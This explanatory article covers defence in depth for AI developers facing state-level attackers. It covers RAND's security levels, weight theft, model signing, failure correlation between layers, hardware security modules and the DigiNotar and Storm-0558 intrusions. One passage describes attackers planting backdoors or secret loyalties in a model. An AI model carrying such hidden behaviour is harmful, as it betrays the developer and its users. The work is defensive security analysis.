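# Defence in depth against state-level attackers in machine-learning security

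## State-level attackers and what they want from an AI developer

Defence in depth means protecting something with several controls in a row, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the next. A control is a single protective measure, such as a locked room, a password, or a rule that two people must approve a change. The phrase came to computer security from military planning, and the practice is now standard advice for companies that build large AI models. Much of what such a company owns is contained in one very large file, the model's weights. These are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

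Most companies plan their security around criminals, but an AI developer also has to plan for governments. A state-level attacker is a government hacking organisation, or a group with comparable money, staff, skill and patience. Security companies usually call such an attacker an advanced persistent threat.

### How states differ from criminals

A criminal group has to earn its money back, so it tends to move on when a target holds out. A state agency can pursue one target for years and reuse its tools. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of a web browser flaw that might cost $500,000 to find or buy. An agency that already has it can use it again for very little, so the price of the tool is a poor guide to what an attack costs a state. Most state groups also stay hidden for years. National-security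 experts told the RAND team that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public, so any count of published incidents is too low.

The browser flaw is a zero-day, a weakness that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Criminals find or buy zero-days one at a time, while leading agencies keep stocks of them. RAND (2024) gives the example of OpenSSL, a program that encrypts a large share of internet traffic, whose users learned of 21 high-severity flaws over nine years. Since attackers often find flaws years before anyone reports them, a capable agency probably holds several unreported OpenSSL flaws at any moment. Attackers also use older flaws. The intruders who broke into the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed that flaw more than two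 years earlier.

States also gain access through employees and suppliers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes applicants who obtained remote IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder breaks into a company that the target trusts and hides the attack in something it delivers, such as a software update, a code library or a piece of hardware, which the target then willingly installs.

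State attackers still face limits. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of how attackers might tamper with models, points out that even governments have a limited number of zero-days and may not want to use one on a minor target, since doing so risks revealing the flaw. A government that gets caught also faces diplomatic damage and retaliation. These limits matter less as the target becomes more valuable.

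### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Nevo and colleagues sort attacks into five "operational capacities" and pair each with a security level. A system reaches a level when it can probably stop attacks of the matching capacity.

| Capacity | Typical attacker | Size of one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
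| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

An insider has far less money than a syndicate but starts with access, and the RAND team grouped them because defending against either costs about the same. State-level attackers occupy the bottom two rows of the table, OC4 and OC5. The leading countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few they care about most. The security-level definitions also grow more cautious towards the bottom of the table. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations.

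*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of detailed requirements for the highest security level, still uses the scale's OC5 attacker, with the same figures of about 1,000 people whose expertise runs years ahead of public knowledge, up to $1 billion, and several years to spend it. The standard is meant mainly for developers whose models are close to doing AI research without human help. Today's companies are well short of it. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* relayed security reviews that placed both firms at or just below level three of five.

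To work out what each level has to withstand, Nevo and colleagues listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access-control system and going around it. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical entry, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and blackmail. The team then asked experts to help estimate the chance, in bands of 20 percentage points, that a single operation of each capacity would succeed with each vector.

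Criminals and states come out level on some of the cheap methods. Both have better than an 80 per cent chance of tricking an employee. The gap opens where an attack needs an institution behind it:

- **Drawing on a large stock of zero-days:** 20 to 40 per cent for a criminal syndicate, above 80 per cent for a top-priority state operation.
- **Getting its own candidate hired by the developer:** at most 20 per cent for the syndicate, above 80 per cent for the state.
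- **Reaching a network that has no connection to the outside:** 20 to 40 per cent for the syndicate and also for a standard state operation, but 60 to 80 per cent for a top-priority one.

The syndicate's chances are 60 per cent or higher on 13 of the 38 methods, and the top-priority operation's are that high on 29.

These are rough judgements from 2024, and the way the team framed the question pushes them upwards. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic security, plus any particular defence that a method targets. An attack counts as a success if it makes progress towards the weights, even though several steps may remain. Other factors push the estimates down, chiefly attacks unknown outside the agencies. The experts agreed fairly well about criminals but much less about states, so the right-hand figures in each comparison are less certain.

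### Stealing, altering, disrupting

The 38 methods all concern theft. The RAND team deliberately left out attacks that change a model or stop work on it. The SL5 draft has no comparable estimates for those attacks, although it aims to protect all three properties that security engineers traditionally list: confidentiality (nothing is stolen), integrity (nothing is tampered with) and availability (systems keep working).

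Theft has the most obvious benefit, because the thief gets a trained model without paying to train it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since surpassed. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a leader of the group behind the SL5 draft, adds that whoever steals the weights can also remove the safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Copies of one Meta model and one from the French company Mistral have, however, leaked onto the internet. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak reassurance, because the best operations rarely come to light.

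Besides the weights, an attacker may want the techniques behind a model, some of which can be explained in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's follow-up report, identifies 44 ways to steal them. A rival can also copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training a new model on the existing model's answers. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes the Chinese government as probably aware of it, which is a weaker charge than directing it. Protecting the weights does not prevent distillation, because distillation requires only the model's answers.

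An attacker who alters a model leaves it with the developer, who then delivers it to customers. The change might be a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) or a secret loyalty (a lasting bias towards somebody's interests). *AI Integrity* gives the example of a military drone that works normally in tests but fails to engage any target carrying the enemy's markings. It rates states as the most likely to attempt this kind of attack.

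Attackers who seek disruption want to slow the developer's progress. Thiergart argues that the motive for sabotage will grow if Chinese models become as good as American ones, which may happen soon and would leave little to steal. Once AI systems do most AI research, a small lead could grow very fast, and a developer that loses a few weeks at the wrong moment might never catch up. This argument depends on progress compounding in that way, and Thiergart concedes that nobody knows how much time a victim would have to recover. Destructive attacks have already happened. In 2017, NotPetya, a data-wiping program that Western governments blamed on the Russian military, did damage estimated at more than $10 billion. Sabotage can also be quiet. An attacker could slightly corrupt data or code so that each training run turns out a little worse than it should, so defences against tampering matter here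 too.

### Where the valuable things sit

The map below shows a developer's systems in simplified form, with material flowing from top to bottom.

```
  web pages, data vendors       engineers, outside code
             |                             |
             v                             v
       [ DATA STORE ]              [ CODE AND BUILD ]
             |                             |
             +--------------+--------------+
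                            |
                            v
                  [ TRAINING CLUSTER ]     weights, changing
                            |
                            v
                    [ WEIGHT STORE ] <---- [ SIGNING KEY ]
                            |
                            v
                  [ SERVING MACHINES ]     weights, in use
                            |
                            v
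                          users
```

The data store holds the training text and images, much of it from outside the company. A separate system holds the code that filters the data and runs the training. Engineers change this code every day and combine it with software that other people wrote. The training cluster is a building full of specialised chips. It holds the weights in memory while they change and regularly saves a snapshot, called a checkpoint. The finished weights go to a store, and each group of serving machines that answers users' questions gets its own copy from there. The signing key is a secret number that fits on one line, and the developer can keep it in a single device.

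A thief is interested in the lower half of the map. Someone who wants to alter the model may do better at the top, since every later stage inherits a change made there. A saboteur could strike almost anywhere. Real companies are less orderly than the map. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops. The SL5 draft would put every machine that handles the most sensitive weights in isolated enclaves.

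### Signing and checking a model file

The signing key protects the step between the weight store and the serving machines, and it relies on a hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, which is always 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single weight in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash.

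A digital signature ties a hash to the holder of a key. The developer creates two linked numbers, a secret signing key *sk* and a public verification key *pk*. Suppose the developer has just finished a one-terabyte model file, *M*.

1. The signing device receives the hash *h* = H(*M*) and computes the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *h*).
2. The developer sends *M* and *s* to the serving machines, which already hold *pk*.
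3. Each machine computes the hash of the file that actually arrived, *M′*, and runs Verify(*pk*, H(*M′*), *s*).
4. If the check passes, the machine loads the model. If an intruder has changed even one number on the way, the check fails and the machine refuses the file.

Signing is a strong control, but it only catches changes made after the model is signed. If somebody poisoned the training data earlier, the developer will sign the damaged model in good faith and every check will pass. An intruder who can use the signing device can get a valid signature on their own file. Signing also does not hide the model's contents, so it does not slow down a thief.

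### The argument for combining controls

The case for defence in depth is that an attacker with a state's resources can defeat any single control by breaking it, using an authorised person's access, or taking a route it does not cover, so protection must come from a combination of controls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues hold that no single measure gives complete protection, because different methods of attack can each succeed independently. RAND's benchmarks for protecting model weights specify two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

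The premise slightly overstates the evidence. Nevo and colleagues' experts gave even a top-priority state operation only a 40 to 60 per cent chance of getting through physical hardware protection, which is poor odds for the defender but far from certain defeat. The conclusion is also open to dispute, because some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, however many layers it had. Layers also help only against an attacker who has to pass through all of them. Extra protection against software flaws does not make up for an employee who takes a bribe, and a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine lets a thief avoid the other defences.

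## How layers of defence multiply, and when they do not

The phrase "defence in depth" comes from the First World War, when the French and German armies dug several connected lines of trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front ran into another line behind it. According to *Defense in Depth*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, engineers at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed the military language. Their "lines of defense" included sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a last-resort device that would have destroyed the reactor to save its operators. By 1965 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission was applying "defense in depth" to civilian reactors.

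Computer security took up the idea decades later. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, cite a 2002 US Defense Department directive. They also find that security specialists, unlike nuclear engineers, never agreed on what a layer is. Some count the barriers between an intruder and the data, while others count types of measure, such as physical, technical and administrative.

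### Multiplying independent layers

Suppose a thief must get past four layers to reach the weights, and each layer on its own fails against a tenth of attacks. Write F₁ for the failure of the first layer, F₂ for the second, and so on. The chance that all four fail is

P = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁, F₂) × P(F₄ | F₁, F₂, F₃)

where the bar means "given that". This is true of any four layers. If the layers also fail independently, beating the first tells us nothing about the thief's chances against the second, so every term is just 0.1:

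P = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

When the failure rates of four mediocre controls multiply, one attack in 10,000 succeeds. The four together are as effective as one superb control, which explains the appeal of layering. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same multiplication to techniques for making AI systems safe, and calculates a joint failure rate of one in ten billion from individual rates of one in a hundred. In practice, people seldom do this calculation. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

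### Common causes

Layers of defence do not multiply when one event or weakness defeats several of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation sequence. As Ee and colleagues recount, that bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, leaving only a low-voltage switch. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, one tsunami cut off the external power lines, the emergency generators and several of the backup batteries.

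The nuclear industry has published guidance on modelling such failures since 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The most basic tool is the beta-factor model. It divides each layer's failure probability, *q*, into a shared part, β*q*, and a private part, (1 − β)*q*. When the shared cause occurs, every layer fails together. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide for users of reliability software, lists this all-or-nothing rule as the model's main assumption. For *n* layers:

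P = β*q* + (1 − β*q*) × [(1 − β)*q*]ⁿ

Take the same four layers and let a tenth of each one's failure probability be shared, so β = 0.1. Then

P = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09⁴ ≈ 0.01 + 0.00006 ≈ 0.01

The result is a hundred times worse than if the layers failed independently, even though each layer alone is as good as before. The table gives the chance that all layers fail when there are two, four and eight of them, the numbers of layers in RAND's benchmarks for SL3, SL4 and SL5.

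| Layers | Fully independent | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0101 |
| 8 | 0.00000001 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |

If the layers share any cause of failure, the probability that they all fail is at least β*q*. Going from four layers to eight cuts that probability by a factor of 10,000 if the layers are independent, but barely changes it if a tenth of their failures are shared. Halving the shared part would lower the last column's figures for four and eight layers to about 0.005, which no number of extra layers could do.

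These values of β are illustrative, since nobody has published a measured one for an AI developer's defences. The model is also crude, because a real weakness might defeat two layers out of four and leave the other two intact. It is useful mainly for directing attention to what the layers have in common. The NRC groups reactor components that share a purpose, a manufacturer, a maintenance routine or an environment, and treats the components in each group as likely to fail together. A company can group its security controls in the same way.

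### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

An experiment suggests that having different people build each layer independently is less of a remedy than one would expect. In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. The scheme assumes that different teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

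In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each student. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

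Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results more than 99 per cent of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, roughly 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together. A program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed on all of those tests too, though independent failures would have coincided less than once on average.

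Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the same mistakes appeared on both sides of the country. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places.

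Knight and Leveson concluded only that the reliability of N-version programming "may not be as high as theory predicts", not that the method is useless. Their programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and the faults were accidental. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The question has come up again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, but those versions may not be independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers a company that uses similar AI models to write its code, defend it and test it. If the models tend to overlook the same type of flaw, that flaw will get into the code and past both the reviewer and the tester. The paper also cites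 evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable. An AI developer that has its own model review code written by the same model therefore has less than two full layers of defence.

### Layers with different weaknesses

Knight and Leveson studied accidents. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, carried the mathematics over to deliberate attacks, using two intrusion detectors as their example. Let θ_A(*x*) be the chance that detector A misses a particular attack *x*, and θ_B(*x*) the same for detector B. Averaged over all the attacks that might come, these give overall miss rates Q_A and Q_B. Even if the two detectors have no influence on each other during any given attack, the chance that both miss the next one is

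P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the attacks that are hard for A to stop are also hard for B to stop, and negative when A tends to stop the attacks that B misses.

For example, if half of all attacks are noisy and half are quiet, a detector that misses 10 per cent of the noisy ones and 50 per cent of the quiet ones has an overall miss rate of 30 per cent. If a second detector has the same miss rate for each type, the two together miss 13 per cent of attacks, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates would give 9 per cent. If the second detector instead misses 50 per cent of the noisy attacks and 10 per cent of the quiet ones, its overall miss rate is still 30 per cent, but the pair misses only 5 per cent. The two detectors with the best individual scores may therefore not make the best pair.

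The second pair also holds up better against an attacker who knows how it works. Someone who sends only quiet attacks gets past the matching detectors 25 per cent of the time, but past the opposite ones still only 5 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers control the mix of attacks, and they want test results reported for each type because a single average hides the differences between them.

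They describe three ways to make layers differ. Separation uses different buildings, power supplies or development teams to keep a problem in one layer from reaching another. It can at best make the layers independent, and any influence they still share makes them more likely to fail together. Forced diversity goes further and requires different methods, such as a different algorithm or a different supplier's product. In tailored diversity, the designer works out which attacks are most likely to get through the existing layers and makes the next layer especially strong against those. In principle such layers can do better than independent ones, as the opposite detectors do, but the designer has to know where each layer is weak.

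### Several routes and many attempts

Multiplication applies to layers on the same route. When there are several routes to the same target, the risks add up. Imagine a well-defended weight store that an attacker has a 0.0001 chance of breaking into, a group of serving machines at 0.01, and a forgotten copy on a researcher's laptop at 0.2. An attacker who tries all three, with independent results, succeeds with probability

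P = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)(1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.21

Making the weight store impregnable would lower the total risk by less than 0.0001, whereas halving the risk to the laptop would lower it to about 0.11. Whether the attacks' outcomes are independent matters little here, because the total must lie between the largest single risk, 0.2, and the sum of the risks, 0.2101.

Duplicates have the same effect. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, which direct traffic to every web address. Thirteen sites protect well against fire and flood, since one surviving server can keep the service going. But if breaking into any one server lets an intruder corrupt the whole set, each additional server is another target. Extra copies of model weights likewise increase the risk of theft. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least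 one of twenty is about 18 per cent.

Repeated attempts add up as well. If each campaign against a developer has a chance *p* of success, and campaigns are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 50, the total risk is about 39 per cent. Fifty campaigns is a small number for attackers of this class, given RAND's estimate that a leading state can run more than 100 standard operations a year against all its targets. To keep the total risk from fifty campaigns below 1 per cent, a developer would have to keep each campaign's chance of success to about one in 5,000.

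### An attacker who learns

All these formulas treat attacks as random events. Littlewood and Strigini defend this use of probability against the objection that attackers act deliberately. They argue that the defender does not know when or how an attack will come, even though the attacker may, and that a probability can express the defender's uncertainty. They concede that for one-off attacks by hostile governments, extrapolating from past data is "close to impossible". Comparisons that hold over a wide range of numbers are still useful, such as the finding that a shared weakness limits how much protection extra layers can add.

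The largest omission is that a state-level attacker can choose the easiest route. He can study the target for months, and buy the same security products to practise on. If the developer in the example secures the laptop, the attacker moves on to the serving machines. Spreading a security budget evenly over the routes may therefore reduce the risk much less than the averages suggest.

The figure of 39 per cent can also be wrong in either direction. An intruder who fails in March and returns in June with a map of the network has a better chance than he had before, which raises the overall risk. But if the 1 per cent expresses doubt about whether the system contains a fatal flaw at all, then all fifty campaigns succeed or all fifty fail, and the overall risk stays at 1 per cent.

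The formulas also leave out time, which makes them underestimate the defence. A layer that only slows an intruder counts as a failure in the multiplication, but it may give staff the hours they need to notice and respond. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent, overlapping layers for AI, but warns that they are unlikely to be enough on their own because the approach concentrates on accidents and malfunctions.

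### When an extra layer makes things worse

The additional layers discussed so far have at worst wasted money, but the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that an additional layer can do harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan warned that more guards might make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

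An extra component can add a new common cause of failure. Sagan gives the example of a passenger jet, and assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures cause a fire or explosion that destroys the other engines. Suppose that each engine has a 1 per cent chance of failing and that the aircraft can fly on one. A single-engine aircraft would be lost 1 per cent of the time, a twin about 0.8 per cent, and a three-engine aircraft about 1.2 per cent, because any of its three engines could destroy the others. The shared risk here grows with each added engine, whereas in the beta-factor model it stayed the same as layers were added.

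Extra guards, like extra engines, can add risk. In 1984, after death threats against the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, officials posted extra security staff at her residence. Two of her own bodyguards, one of them newly added, killed her that October. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, cites a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is an extra administrator, or a monitoring program with access to every machine.

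The second reason is social shirking, where people take less care because they expect somebody else to catch the mistake. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, a comment on Sagan's article, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently crashed because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed it, and Norman guesses that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. He adds a danger that Sagan does not list, which is that the most dedicated employees are the ones who prop doors open when security gets in the way of their work.

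Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, or taking greater risks because a backup exists. He interprets the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. Managers at the company that made the booster rockets first wanted to delay the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds when an official reminded them that a second rubber seal backed up the first. The cold impaired both seals. Other accounts put more emphasis on pressure to launch, or on NASA's habit of accepting small deviations.

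Matthew Bunn, a nuclear-security researcher at Harvard, replied that the harm done by extra guards depends on numbers nobody has. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force does best with two guards, at 84 per cent, and is worthless with six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, changed one assumption, so that each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value. The force then reaches about 92 per cent with five guards and never becomes worthless. Bunn also notes that a force of twenty can survive one traitor where a force of five might not, and that a larger force can have two people present for every critical task.

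A later simulation gave Sagan partial support. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* modelled a force that keeps hiring guards whenever the public feels unsafe. Infiltrators among the recruits made security worse, and shirking added to the harm. Overcompensation alone did not reverse the security gains from hiring. The simulation shows what would happen if Sagan's mechanisms operate as he describes, but not how often they do.

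Most of Sagan's examples add more of the same thing: another engine, another seal, another guard. His objection is weaker against a layer of a different kind, such as a locked device that no guard can open, because corrupting a guard does not open the device. Sagan supports this sort of layering. In their joint guide, he and Bunn describe a study in which testers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal without detection, in about five minutes on average. They still conclude that a system with genuine defence in depth can make it very difficult for an insider to get past every layer.

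Bunn wants a system tested as a whole to find out whether it is genuine in that sense. In exercises at American nuclear sites, mock attackers with laser-tag-style weapons try to break in past the fences, alarms and guards together. These exercises have exposed weaknesses that the sites then fixed. Their one unavoidable flaw is that the guards know when a test is taking place.

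## Hardware security modules and the use of a key without stealing it

A signing key is short enough to copy in an instant, and a thief who has it can sign any file on any computer for as long as other machines trust the key. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and signs with it, but never releases it in readable form. Most modules are expansion cards or rack-mounted boxes, though some plug into a USB port.

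### One signing request

Suppose a developer wants to release the finished model file *M*. The release system, an ordinary server that packages models for delivery, has to get a signature from the module.

1. The release system computes the hash *h* = H(*M*). The module will receive only these 256 bits, never the weights.
2. The release system opens an encrypted connection to the module and proves its identity with a password or a certificate.
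3. It asks the module to sign *h* with a particular key.
4. The module checks its policy: whether this client may use this key, whether the key may make this kind of signature, and whether an operator has activated it. Activation often takes a smartcard and a PIN, and some owners require cards from several people.
5. The module computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *h*) internally, returns *s*, and adds the request to its log.

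Ideally, the secret key *sk* has never existed outside the module. The module draws random bits from physical noise in its circuits, computes *sk* and the public key *pk* from them, and exports only *pk*. Since devices break, the owner also needs a backup. The module encrypts *sk* under a second key, called a wrapping key, and exports the result, which only a module holding the same wrapping key can decrypt. A backup module can also sign with *sk*, so it needs the same protection as the original.

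Buyers usually judge a module by its level under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic devices and software. Each level adds security requirements to those of the level below.

| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms, correctly implemented; no special physical protection |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering; separate roles for operators and administrators |
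| 3 | Erases its keys if someone opens the cover; identifies each operator; lets secret keys in or out only under protection, such as encryption |
| 4 | Detects penetration from any direction; withstands abnormal voltage and temperature; requires multi-factor login |

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues makes Level 3 the minimum for the devices that encrypt traffic between a developer's sites. A certificate applies to one product with specific firmware and a specific configuration. The testing laboratory does not examine the buyer's network, who keeps the smartcards, or which servers may request signatures. A product that passes may still have flaws that the tests were not designed to find.

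### DigiNotar: valid signatures from an intact module

An attacker can extract a key, which means obtaining *sk* itself, or misuse it, which means getting the module to sign the attacker's file while *sk* stays inside it. Misuse requires control of a system that is allowed to request signatures. An intruder on the release system replaces H(*M*) with H(*M′*) in the first step. The client and its password are genuine and the policy allows the request, so the module signs the hash and every serving machine accepts the result.

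This happened in 2011 to DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, which signed certificates stating which public key belongs to which website. Browsers around the world trusted its signature. Its main module and the servers that used it stood in a room behind a hand scanner, a PIN pad and interlocking doors. *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security company Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), traces how an intruder reached them over the network. He broke into outdated web servers on 17 June, tunnelled into the secure segment by 1 July, and obtained his first fake certificate on 10 July. The investigators counted at least 531 fakes. One covered all of Google's sites, and someone used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. Several traces pointed to an intruder in Iran, but the investigators did not establish whether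 he worked for the state.

DigiNotar's private keys could not leave the hardware security module unencrypted, but the intruder could use them without removing them. DigiNotar had two people approve each customer's request in an office application before it reached the certificate server. The server's software then had the module sign whatever arrived, so an intruder who controlled the server could get certificates signed without that approval.

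The intruder still needed active keys, and activating them took a smartcard and a PIN. Hoogstraaten and colleagues had only indirect evidence that staff had left the cards in the module. The server logs showed that many of DigiNotar's authorities were automatically publishing signed lists of cancelled certificates, which required an active key, so this routine job kept those keys active around the clock. DigiNotar had no record of when anyone had used the cards. One card, for an authority serving payment terminals, had reportedly been in a vault throughout. The intruder had taken over that authority's server as well, but its keys were the only ones the investigators could rule out as misused.

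Stopping the misuse of a key should be easier than recovering from its extraction, because the owner can shut the intruder out and cancel the bad signatures, but cancelling them requires a reliable list. DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers the intruder controlled. He deleted records, and the company missed a fraudulent Google certificate when it cancelled the others in July. An internet user in Iran found it on 28 August, after his browser displayed a warning. Nobody could say what else the module had signed, so browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, as they would have if its keys had been stolen, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

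### Storm-0558: signatures made somewhere else

A thief who extracts a key can use it to sign data on his own computers, where the owner can't enforce policies or log its use. The best-documented case involves Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government. From May 2023 the group read other people's email by forging access tokens, which are short signed statements that a user has logged in. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the group had signed the tokens with a key that Microsoft created in 2016.

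That key was for consumer accounts and should not have opened business or government mail. At customers' request, Microsoft had published a common list of active keys for both systems, but it had not properly updated the software that checks tokens to tell the two kinds apart. Business mail servers therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The stolen key and the validation error together gave the group access to essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, but it took mail from only 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

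The key should also have been out of use by then, because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and the company stopped replacing them altogether that year after a major outage linked to the manual process. No alarm warned staff that an old key was still active.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion in mid-June, through an alert its analysts had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". It flagged unusual mailbox access using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. The alert had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated.

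Nobody has established how or when the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who copied the key at its creation to a secret quantum computer. Its post *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) described a probable route in which a signing server crashed in 2021 and a saved copy of its memory, containing the key, ended up where a hacked engineer's account could reach it. Microsoft never found a memory file containing the key, and told the Cyber Safety Review Board so in November 2023, but did not correct the post until March 2024. A leak of this kind is still the company's leading hypothesis. If it is right, an HSM would probably have prevented the theft, because the key would never have been in the server's memory.

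Microsoft has since moved these keys into HSMs and replaces them automatically, according to its progress report *Securing our future* (2025). Microsoft also moved the consumer signing service, the software that requests the signatures, onto confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts to keep out other software on the same computer. By November 2025 it had done the same for about 95 per cent of the machines that sign business tokens, according to its *Secure Future Initiative what's new*. The HSMs make the keys harder to extract, but an intruder who controlled the signing service could still use an HSM to sign tokens, so protecting that service makes the keys harder to misuse.

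The Board accepts that conventional HSMs may be impractical for some very large services, but an AI developer signing a few model releases a week does not have that problem.

### Flaws in the devices

Researchers have also found ways to extract keys from the hardware itself, with the access required ranging from none to having the device on a laboratory bench.

In 2017, a team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic published ROCA, an attack that needs only the public key to recover RSA private keys generated by a flawed software library from the German chip maker Infineon. An RSA public key contains the product *N* = *p* × *q* of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds *p* and *q* can compute the private key. To generate keys faster, Infineon's library picked primes with a special structure, which left far fewer possibilities to search. The team estimated that recovering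 a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 140 years of computing on one processor core, or $20,000 to $40,000 of rented time, which is a trivial sum for a state. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, and some of the vulnerable chips had passed certification under the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. Owners who had generated their keys elsewhere and loaded them onto the chip were safe, so the usual advice to generate keys inside the device had made things worse.

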